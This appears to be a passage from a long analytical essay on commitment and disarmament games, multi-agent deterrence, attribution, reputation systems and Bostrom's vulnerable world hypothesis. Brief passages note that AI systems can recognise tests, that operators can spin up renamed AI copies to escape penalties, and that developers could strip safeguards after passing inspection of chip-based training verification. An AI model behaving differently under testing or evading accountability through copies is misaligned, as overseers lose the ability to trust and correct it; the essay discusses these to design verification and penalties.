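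All of these depend on each program reading the code that will actually run. That is difficult for modern AI systems, because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. Simulating such a system helps only if it behaves the same way in the simulation as in real use, and some systems can recognise tests. An agent that lets its rival simulate a powerful system also gives the rival a copy of it. Two states would probably need a third party to run the simulations, and both would have to trust that party.

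### Extortion and races to commit first

Programs that can support fair bargains can also support unfair ones. Suppose A submits its program for the prisoner's dilemma first, and the program defects 60 per cent of the time against a program that always cooperates and every time against any other. If B submits the program that always cooperates, B gets 3 when A cooperates and 0 when A defects, which averages 1.2. Any other program gets B at most 1, so B does best to submit the one that always cooperates. A then averages 3.6, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

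The coin game changes in the same way. If A can bind itself to start the war unless it gets the coin, B hands the coin over. Landis and Schwartzbach extend the example of the letters of last resort to show what happens when both sides can bind themselves. In their version, an enemy orders its submarines to attack Britain if the prime minister's letter orders retaliation, and its spies are certain to learn what the letter contains. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave Britain defenceless. If the prime minister had moved first, Britain could have declared that it would attack unless its enemies renounced retaliation, and they would have had to comply.

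Moving first is therefore an advantage, and agents may rush to do so. Clifton compares the resulting "commitment race" to a game of chicken in which each driver wants to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see. If both do it at once, they crash. A policy of never giving in to threats protects an agent only if the threatener learns of it while still able to back down.

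Transparency can make such races better or worse. It may let a state discover a rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but it also gives a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen. So it also matters which commitments agents are able to make. Clifton points out that the law enforces contracts but does not usually let people publicly commit to going to prison if they fail to carry out a threat. A designer could follow the same rule by helping agents commit to restraint but not to doing harm. The rule would not settle every case, since a commitment to retaliate is both a threat and a defence.

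Small details can decide whether an arrangement invites extortion. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller that can bind itself to a course of action can force the buyer to dispute a delivery that arrived, and the buyer then loses a deposit. The other system resists such attacks. They also showed that testing for this weakness is easy with two agents who see all of each other's moves, but can be intractable with more agents.

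### Giving up options in turns

Agents can also use commitments to become less dangerous. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies agents that take turns permanently giving up options before they play. One example adds a "painful" move to the prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B chooses painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
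| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A chooses painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is best for each agent whatever the other does, so without disarmament both get 1. Suppose A gives up the ability to defect. If B doesn't do the same, B will defect, and A's best reply is the painful move, which leaves both with 0.5. If B also gives up the ability to defect, cooperating becomes the best move for each, and both get 3. B therefore disarms too, and A is willing to go first because it can foresee this.

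The painful move makes the sequence possible. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, B would respond to A's first step by defecting and would get 4. Here A gives up the option that tempts it to attack but keeps the painful move, which leaves B worse off if B refuses. If B did refuse, A would use the move because it would then get 0.5 from it and 0 from cooperating.

*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) applies the idea to weapons. Each agent has weapon *x*, which adds 1 to its user's payoff and subtracts 2 from the victim's, and weapon *y*, which subtracts 2 from the victim's payoff without changing its user's. Without disarmament, both agents can be expected to use only *x*, which leaves each with −1. They do better if A scraps *x*, then B scraps both weapons, and then A scraps *y*. If B stops after A's first step, it can gain 1 by using *x*, but A can reply with *y*,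 so B ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would get by continuing. In both examples, the weapon suited to retaliation is kept longer than the one worth attacking with.

It can be hard to tell whether a workable sequence exists. If agents must give up each option entirely or not at all, the problem is NP-complete, even with only three steps. A computer can check a proposed sequence quickly, but nobody knows a method that settles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. If two agents have ten options each, a computer can try every combination of options they might keep, since there are only about a million. With thirty options each, there are about a billion billion.

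### Cutting weapons by fractions

Agents have a better chance of disarming if they can give up part of a weapon. Suppose each agent has only *x*, and the harm and benefit from using it are proportional to how much of it remains. Neither will scrap all of it first, because the other would keep its own and gain 1. But Deng and Conitzer (2018) show that they can take turns halving what they have left.

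| Step | A keeps | B keeps | A's payoff if cuts stop here | B's payoff if cuts stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A halves | 1/2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A halves | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B halves | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the cuts continue, both payoffs approach 0. A would get less than 0 by stopping on any of its turns. B would get exactly 0 by stopping after one of A's cuts, so it gains nothing by stopping, and if A's cuts were slightly smaller, B would do better to continue. If A instead scrapped three quarters of its weapon at once, B could stop there and get 0.5.

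The agents must not know which cut will be the last, or the series would unravel from the end, like a repeated game with a known final round. Deng and Conitzer solve this with a public random draw after every step, which decides whether disarmament ends. In their example, two agents in a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly lower the maximum probability with which each can defect. If each draw has a 10 per cent chance of ending the process, an agent can cut its maximum by up to 63 per cent at a time without giving the other a reason to stop.

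Deng and Conitzer prove a result that resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. When two agents can cap the probability of each move, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself at the start, or another at least as good for both. Deng and Conitzer extend this to any number of agents that give up fractions of weapons, as long as the outcome doesn't require anyone to use a weapon that harms its owner. Disarming need not take many steps. If two agents each halve their arsenals ten times, both end up with less than a thousandth of what they started with. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms, so the agents still need to agree on the sequence of steps.

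For real weapons, the theory supports small alternating cuts, none so large that the other side would rather exploit it than continue. It also supports giving up first-strike weapons before weapons that are useful mainly for retaliation. But the halving result assumes that the damage an attack can do falls in proportion to the arsenal. If 50 warheads are enough to destroy a rival, cutting from 1,000 to 100 barely changes that damage, and most of the danger comes from the cuts below 50. An agent with a single weapon that can destroy everyone can't disarm gradually at all.

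Such an agent could still reduce the chance that a sudden order to use the weapon succeeds. It might store the warhead far from the missile, or require keys held by several people. Deng and Conitzer suggest tying an option to something random, such as the weather. If an agent can't use a weapon on cloudy days and 30 per cent of days are cloudy, the highest probability with which it can plan to use the weapon is 70 per cent. (A patient attacker could wait for the sun, so the restriction works only if the agent can't choose the day.)

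Neither paper covers agents that observe each other's cuts imperfectly or can rearm, although both problems grow more serious as arsenals shrink.

### Making a clash less costly

Some agents will keep threatening each other because each expects to win, but they may still be able to make the clash less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no agent worse off, however the agents would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim.

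If each country expects to get its way and receive a payoff of 5, the two cannot agree on a single outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. But they can agree to write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and carry out whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices.

| Choices | Payoffs if carried out directly | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
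| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| A sends its navy, B announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

When A writes "navy" and B writes "announce", a lottery gives A control of the whole seaway with a probability of two thirds and B with a probability of one third. Control is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, so the lottery is worth 5 to A and 2 to B. When both write "navy", an even lottery decides whether they share the disputed waters or fight. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, but their own formula gives −4.)

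Each payoff under the agreement is 0.6 times the original plus 2. This doesn't change which of any two choices a country prefers, so we can reasonably assume that each country writes down what it would have done without the agreement. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they write down.

The agreement halves the chance that a clash leads to war, but it can't remove that chance without changing how the countries play. If a clash on paper never led to fighting, both would have more reason to write "navy". And if the lottery result requires them to fight, both would rather not, so the credibility problem returns.

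Sauerberg and Oesterheld use only promises that outsiders can check afterwards by looking at what each side did. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can then enforce these promises. The countries can prove a lottery was fair by using public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss. In an earlier scheme, each agent sent a representative with altered goals, which works only if others can see the representative's reasoning.

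Checking afterwards whether an agreement was kept works for a dispute whose loser survives to complain, but not for a promise not to destroy everyone. Agents that can destroy each other could use agreements checked this way for smaller disputes that might otherwise escalate, but they need to check restraints on the weapons themselves beforehand.

### What others must be able to check

Each arrangement depends on a different observation.

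| Arrangement | What the other agents must know | When they must know it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliation | That the system exists, what triggers it and that nobody will switch it off | Before they decide whether to attack |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | That the step creates a risk its author can't fully control | Before they decide whether to press on |
| Programs that read each other | That the code they read is the code that will run | Before either program acts |
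| Disarmament in turns | That the last cut was real and the weapon has not been replaced | Before they make the next cut |
| Agreement to resolve a clash by lottery | The written choices, the random draw and what each side then did | Afterwards |

Conitzer and Oesterheld stress that when two agents disarm in steps, each must verify the other's step before taking its own. For missiles, inspectors can count launchers and watch their destruction. The Treaty on Open Skies let members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, which Clifton cites as a precedent for mutual auditing between AI developers. Inspections don't have to reveal where the weapons are, so hidden arsenals can still discourage strikes.

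A promise written in software is easy to verify when the software controls what is at stake. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that anyone can read and its creator can no longer change. It can hold a developer's deposit and pay it out if a stated condition occurs. But it can't stop a training run in a data centre, and it depends on someone to report truthfully what happened there.

Several proposals therefore focus on the specialised chips used to train AI systems. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out one in detail. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was processing. The developer would keep records of its training runs to show inspectors how each run had produced the saved weights. Governments would track chip sales so nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

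Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the registered chips, and a snapshot from any of those chips would reveal it, a random sample of 300 registered chips has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. Inspectors must also sample often enough to catch the run before it finishes. A yearly inspection may come too late for a run that takes three months. The main weakness is chips that inspectors don't know about, because sampling registered chips won't reveal what the others are doing.

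Verifying how a developer trained a system also doesn't establish what the system will do. A developer could pass an inspection and later retrain the system or remove its safeguards. Where inspectors had access, they could detect a substitution by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and checking that the deployed system still matches it. They would still have to judge from tests whether the approved system is safe, and a matching fingerprint doesn't show how it will behave in untested situations.

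## Extend deterrence from two agents to many

Most models of deterrence involve two agents. Adding a third changes the reasoning even if everyone's weapons stay the same, because an agent that destroys one rival still has to face the other.

### The three-person duel

Game theorists study this with a three-person duel, or "truel". In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott describe a version in which A hits its target one time in three, B hits two times in three and C never misses. They fire in turn, A first, until only one is left. Anyone may fire into the air.

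B and C aim at each other, since each would rather face A in the final duel. A does best to fire into the air and let them fight. B then hits C with probability 2/3, which leaves A in a duel with B, and A shoots first. A wins that duel with probability 3/7. (A hits at once one time in three, and two times in nine both miss and the duel starts again, so the chance is 1/3 divided by 7/9.) If B misses C, C kills B, and A gets one shot at C before C kills A too. A's chance of surviving is therefore

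2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or about 40 per cent. B's chance is 24/63 and C's is 14/63, so the best shot has the worst prospects. As Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, explain, the best player is the target of the other two.

Shooting to kill in the first round would lower A's overall chance of surviving, to 31 per cent if A aimed at C and 26 per cent if A aimed at B. If A hit B, C would kill A for certain. If A hit C, B would have the first shot in the duel, and A's chance would be only one in seven. But the advantage of weakness depends on the rules. Flitney and Abbott note that with a fixed number of rounds, A may do better by helping B against C.

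If all three are perfect shots and there is no limit on rounds, nobody fires, because whoever kills one opponent is the other's next target. With only two perfect shots, the first to fire wins. The third agent therefore deters attack as a second strike would, because it can punish the attacker even if the victim doesn't survive. In the repeated game used earlier, no amount of patience could keep the peace if a strike had an 80 per cent chance of leaving its victim unable to retaliate. If a third agent would punish the attacker half the time, the chance of escaping punishment falls to 40 per cent, and a discount factor of 0.59 is enough to keep the peace. The third agent in the duel has to shoot the attacker to avoid being shot, but a real bystander might prefer to stay out or to join the winner.

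All this assumes that a shot kills only its target. A gains by waiting because B and C eliminate each other without harming A. If each hit had a 50 per cent chance of also killing the bystander, A's chance after firing into the air would fall to about 20 per cent. If any hit killed all three, there would be no final duel to win, and A would gain nothing from being ignored. Two agents would already have no reason to fire on purpose, as under mutual assured destruction, so a third would add another source of fatal mistakes without adding any deterrence.

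### The United States, Russia and China

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, and that China had about 600 warheads in all. The American defence department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and China never belonged to it.

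Two rivals can settle for equal numbers of warheads, but three cannot if each fears the other two acting together. If each wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, their totals would have to satisfy *a* = *b* + *c*, *b* = *a* + *c* and *c* = *a* + *b*. Adding these equations makes the overall total equal to twice itself, which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich argued in 2022 that this problem makes a three-way balance less stable than the Cold War one.

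How many warheads the United States needs to deter both Russia and China depends on what the warheads are for. In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the size and make-up of American nuclear forces must allow for combined aggression by the two countries. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter replied in *Foreign Affairs* the same year that the existing arsenal can deter both. If the warheads are only for retaliation, McNamara's figure of 400 weapons for the Soviet Union implies that 800 surviving warheads would be enough for two such enemies. But if they must also destroy enemy missiles before launch, every new silo adds a target. China has built about 320 silos in three new fields, and aiming two warheads at each would take 640, more than a third of the deployed American force.

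For deterrence alone, Glaser and his co-authors seem to have the better argument, as long as submarines stay hard to find. Aiming at silos might limit the damage in a war, but it gives the other side a reason to launch early and to build more silos.

A third party also makes it harder to reassure anyone. The United States has long presented its missile interceptors in Alaska and California as protection against North Korea, but they also worry China, whose retaliatory force is much smaller than Russia's.

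The duel between perfect shots has a counterpart here. Suppose three states have 1,500 warheads each, and one uses 800 to disarm a rival. It then has 700 left against the third state's 1,500, which is a reason not to attack unless the third state is an ally. Unlike A, the third state might also be harmed by a war between the other two. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from an American-Russian war could ruin enough harvests to starve more than five billion people, most of them far from the fighting. The figure depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. If the estimate is even roughly right, no large state can count on being safe by staying out of such a war.

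### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that their slow spread would make war less likely. He reasoned that leaders miscalculate in conventional wars because they can hope to win with few losses, but nobody can overlook the prospect of losing several cities. A small nuclear force is enough to pose that threat, and a poor state can protect one by hiding it, because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying every warhead. Waltz thought the rulers of new nuclear states would want to survive as much as anyone else, and so would act with similar caution.

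Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a joint book in 1995, replied that the organisations that control the weapons do not reliably do what would be rational for the state. Military officers tend to see war as inevitable, so they are more willing to fight a preventive one, and some new nuclear states have no civilians who can stop them. Armed forces may also fail to protect their weapons from attack. The American air force left its bombers exposed until civilian analysts, including Wohlstetter, objected. Complicated systems also have accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun.

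Later statistical work gives Waltz some support, though less than it first seemed to. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley found in 2007 that crises were less likely to end in full-scale war the more nuclear states took part. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that war was much less likely between two nuclear states than between two states without the weapons, but more likely if only one had them. Earlier estimates had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but when Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined the question in 2015, they found no significant difference in war for either kind of pair. They did find more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear state. An effect as large as 2.7 million usually means that the data contain almost no cases to estimate it from. A handful of cases can then change the result, such as the war India and Pakistan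 fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

Also in 2009, Michael Horowitz found that new nuclear states were more prone to disputes than experienced ones. His finding fits both Waltz's preference for slow spread and Sagan's worry about the early years.

Waltz and Sagan could both be right, because Waltz's claim is about pairs of states and Sagan's is about failures inside each state. Even if the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less frequent, it could still increase expected deaths. Suppose (with invented figures) that two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills a million people, and that nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.1 per cent but raise the deaths to 100 million. Expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year. We can't rule this out from the statistics, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought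 a nuclear war. The case for spread is weaker still for weapons that would destroy everyone, as in the duel where any hit kills all three.

### When nobody knows who attacked

Unlike a missile launched from a silo, a cyberattack or a smuggled bomb may not reveal where it came from, and each additional agent is another suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of which gets the chance to attack. The defender then sees a signal that may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong agent.

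An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty agent and *y* − 1, a negative number, by retaliating against an innocent one. If the defender thinks an agent is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so it retaliates only if β is at least 1 − *y*.

Uncertainty about who attacked links agents that have no other connection. When one agent becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to blame it for any attack and less reason to blame the others. The defender therefore retaliates less against the others, so they attack more too. Some attackers exploit this by posing as a more likely suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses,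 when North Korea was already notorious for hacking. In the model, attackers imitate aggressive agents and, less obviously, agents whose own attacks are easy to identify.

An example from an earlier draft, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), shows how better detection can make matters worse. There are two potential attackers, A and B, and three equally likely cases: only A gets the chance to attack, only B does, or neither does. A is determined to attack whatever the threat 80 per cent of the time, and B 50 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a sufficient threat deters them. The defender needs to be 75 per cent sure before it retaliates.

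| What the defender sees | After an attack by A, old detector | After an attack by A, new detector | After an attack by B, either detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Evidence against A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evidence against B | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old detector, evidence against B is conclusive, and evidence against A means a 76 per cent chance that A attacked. The defender retaliates in both cases, so A and B attack only when they are determined to. The new detector never misses an attack by A, but it sometimes wrongly blames B. Evidence against B now means only a 38 per cent chance that B attacked, so the defender stops acting on it. B no longer faces retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Because B is now a likelier culprit even when the evidence points to A, the defender's confidence in A's guilt falls to 62 per cent. The defender then stops retaliating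 altogether, so A always attacks too.

Baliga and colleagues sort improvements in evidence by their effect:

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it |
| More attacks detected, and their authors clearly identified | Strengthens it |
| More attacks detected, with identification as good as before | Strengthens it |
| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong agent | Strengthens it |
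| More attacks detected, but their authors hard to identify | Can weaken it |
| More certainty where the evidence already justified retaliation | Can weaken it |

The surprising result in the last row can occur even with a single suspect. In one of the paper's examples, an ambiguous alarm follows three quarters of attacks and also sounds a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time. If a new sensor proves guilt in a third of the cases that used to produce the ambiguous alarm, the remaining alarms are more likely to be false. The defender therefore hesitates to act on them, and the attack rate rises to a third.

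A defender can avoid part of this trouble by committing itself in advance to a policy. Under the best policy, it retaliates more only after some signals, and every attacker attacks less. In another example, the defender raises its rate of retaliation after strong evidence from 50 to 75 per cent and stops retaliating after a signal that is equally likely with or without an attack, since retaliating after such a signal deters nobody. The defender should also direct extra retaliation at the agents it can influence most, who may not be the most aggressive.

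The model assumes that the defender survives to investigate an attack. In 1998 the American defence department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but it had time to discover that the culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel. A state that fears losing its missiles within the hour has much less time to identify its attacker, so forces that can survive an attack are valuable for attribution as well as for retaliation.

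### Punishment by strangers

In a large population, a victim may never meet its attacker again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that strangers can punish the attacker instead, even if each agent knows only its own experience. Suppose that anyone who meets a defector defects against everybody from then on. Defection then spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the agent that started it. The prospect of a general collapse in cooperation deters patient agents from cheating.

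This is fragile, because a single agent that always defects will set off the collapse whatever the others do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no cleverer strategy solves the problem in large anonymous groups. Suppose each of a million agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a "bad apple" that never cooperates. There will be about a hundred bad apples, but the exact number varies by chance, so if a normal agent starts behaving like one, the others can hardly detect the difference. The agent therefore gains at every meeting and provokes almost no response. In equilibrium, an agent can't gain much by switching, so normal agents must already be defecting nearly all the time.

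With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, their formula implies that normal agents can cooperate at most about 20 per cent of the time, however patient they are. If one agent in a hundred is a bad apple, the limit is about 2 per cent.

Agents that can recognise each other may treat each relationship separately and punish only those who cheated them. But they meet each partner less often as the group grows. With the same payoffs and random meetings among *N* agents, deterrence requires a discount factor of at least (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1), which is 0.82 for ten agents and 0.998 for a thousand. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) points out that splitting into smaller groups can help, though the members give up some trade.

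Recognition is also useless without a suitable penalty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) found in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that cooperation in a large population survives bad apples only if the others can push a defector's payoff below the average. Voluntary rewards for people who contribute to a public good don't do this, because someone who neither contributes nor pays rewards still comes out ahead. Compulsory fines can do it, but retaliation that ruins everyone can't, since the defector ends up no worse off than the rest. Cutting one agent off from trade, or disabling its weapons and no one else's, could lower its payoff enough. These theorems concern large populations, so they apply more to firms and software than to nine nuclear states.

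### Agents that can change their names

Personal penalties need an identity that an agent cannot easily drop. Kandori showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with its conduct. Online ratings work this way. But as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a trader who can rejoin a platform under another name can never be worse off than a newcomer. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment at first, although honest newcomers then suffer for what dishonest ones might do.

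Editing a record can be as damaging as abandoning it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2025) studies players who can erase entries from their histories. Such a player can always keep today's record by erasing whatever comes later, so its prospects never get worse. It will make the sacrifice of cooperating only if this noticeably improves its prospects, which can happen only a limited number of times. A player that expects to last a very long time therefore cooperates during a negligible part of its life. Adding false entries has the same effect if honest errors can also enter the record.

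Software agents fit these conditions better than people do. An operator can start a thousand copies of an AI agent, give each a new name and delete the ones with bad records. If cheating gains 1 and a new name costs 0.1, each round of cheating and renaming earns 0.9. A deposit that the agent forfeits when caught can remove this profit, but it has to be at least 4 if only one cheat in four is caught.

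Copying also makes good records less informative. A copy of a trusted agent may keep the original's reputation even after its operator has changed its instructions. And if a thousand operators use the same model, evidence that points to the model does not show which operator is responsible. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, one reckless operator would make it safer for the other 999 to misuse the model.

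A designer should therefore attach records and penalties to something harder to copy than a program, such as the person or firm that runs it, a licence or the registered hardware. The penalty also has to affect whoever makes the decisions. If a thousand copies pursue the same goal, deleting one barely hinders the rest, but suspending the operator's access to computing power stops them all. These penalties don't work on an agent that runs on stolen computers, because it has no operator to suspend and no deposit to lose.

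## Deal with agents that cannot be deterred

Deterrence works only on agents that try to avoid what would hurt them. It fails on agents that want ruin, such as a cult that hopes to bring on the end of the world, and on agents that don't foresee the ruin they will cause. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives an example of failed foresight. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind.

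Still others act by mistake. Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann give an example in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of their Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future*. In 2015 Dugway Proving Ground, an American military site, sent live anthrax spores instead of dead ones to laboratories in eight states.

A threat of ruin doesn't deter an agent that wants ruin, because the agent counts the loss as a gain. It also doesn't deter an agent that doesn't expect ruin and so ignores the loss, or one that acts by mistake and so doesn't weigh the consequences at all. Penalties can still make people more careful beforehand. A laboratory that would lose its licence over a leak has a reason to test its samples twice, but it may still make a mistake.

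Even if each agent is very unlikely to be undeterrable, a large enough group will probably include one who is. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million. If 10,000 people have the means, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them belongs to this group. If five million do, the chance is over 99 per cent.

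### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can un-invent a technology once it is drawn.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if someone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it was. A government could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Eventually someone would have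 destroyed a city, and then others would have done the same.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
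- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few want destruction.

"Devastation" here has a lower threshold than shared ruin. It means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

| Type of vulnerability | Source of the danger | Example |
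|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful agents have an incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear forces that a first strike could reliably destroy |
| 2b | A great many agents each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated agents would decide to use it | A physics experiment with an unforeseen, fatal result |

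Changing incentives can help with types 2a and 2b, because ordinary motives cause the damage in those cases. It does little about type 1, where the danger comes from the apocalyptic residual, or type 0, where nobody sees the danger.

The difference between types 0 and 2a can be small. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the Americans would have done if the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Any resulting disaster would have been of type 2a, because rivalry would have led them to accept a known danger.

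Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a random draw. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. This would help with hidden dangers, but for weapons that anyone could make, the mapmakers would face Szilard's problem, because a published map would also help people who want to cause destruction.

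### Four ways out

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing to stop attacks before they happen, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to avoid a few especially dangerous lines of research.

Changing motives does surprisingly little to reduce the risk from type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the number of willing attackers falls to 500, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that this is enough.

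That leaves policing and global governance, which together amount to a single enforcer. Two other remedies are restricting access to the means of destruction and building defences that limit the damage. The risk of ruin is roughly the number of capable agents, times the chance that each makes an attempt, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The remedies affect these factors differently.

| Remedy | Number of capable agents | Chance that each makes an attempt | Damage from an attempt |
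|---|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | Falls if it disarms the others, but the enforcer remains | Falls among those who fear punishment, but may rise among those it oppresses | Falls if it stops attempts in time |
| Limited access | Falls, at least for a while | Changes little | Falls if the worst weapons stay out of reach |
| Defence and resilience | Stays the same | Falls among those who attack only if they expect to succeed | Falls |

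Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of making an attempt, and every attempt succeeds. By the lifetime formula used earlier, the median time to ruin is 69 years. Cutting the number of agents, the chance of an attempt or the chance of success by 90 per cent raises it to about 690 years, and halving all three raises it to about 550. So three mediocre remedies can do nearly as well as one excellent one, provided that one remedy's failure doesn't weaken the others.

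### A single enforcer

Hobbes wanted a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which is a kind of fear. Fear does not deter someone who wants to die or who sees no danger, so an enforcer has to catch such people before they act.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

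False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than cost. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. A system that flagged 99 per cent of them, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, would produce about eight million false alarms, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that once attacks had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

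Policing must also work in every country, because a single attack from a country that refused to police could kill billions. Bostrom therefore argues that some technologies would require global governance as well. A world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could inspect those states as closely as necessary, perhaps keeping its own arsenal in case one cheated. This would all take years to set up, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it largely unused, but admits this would make oppression easier.

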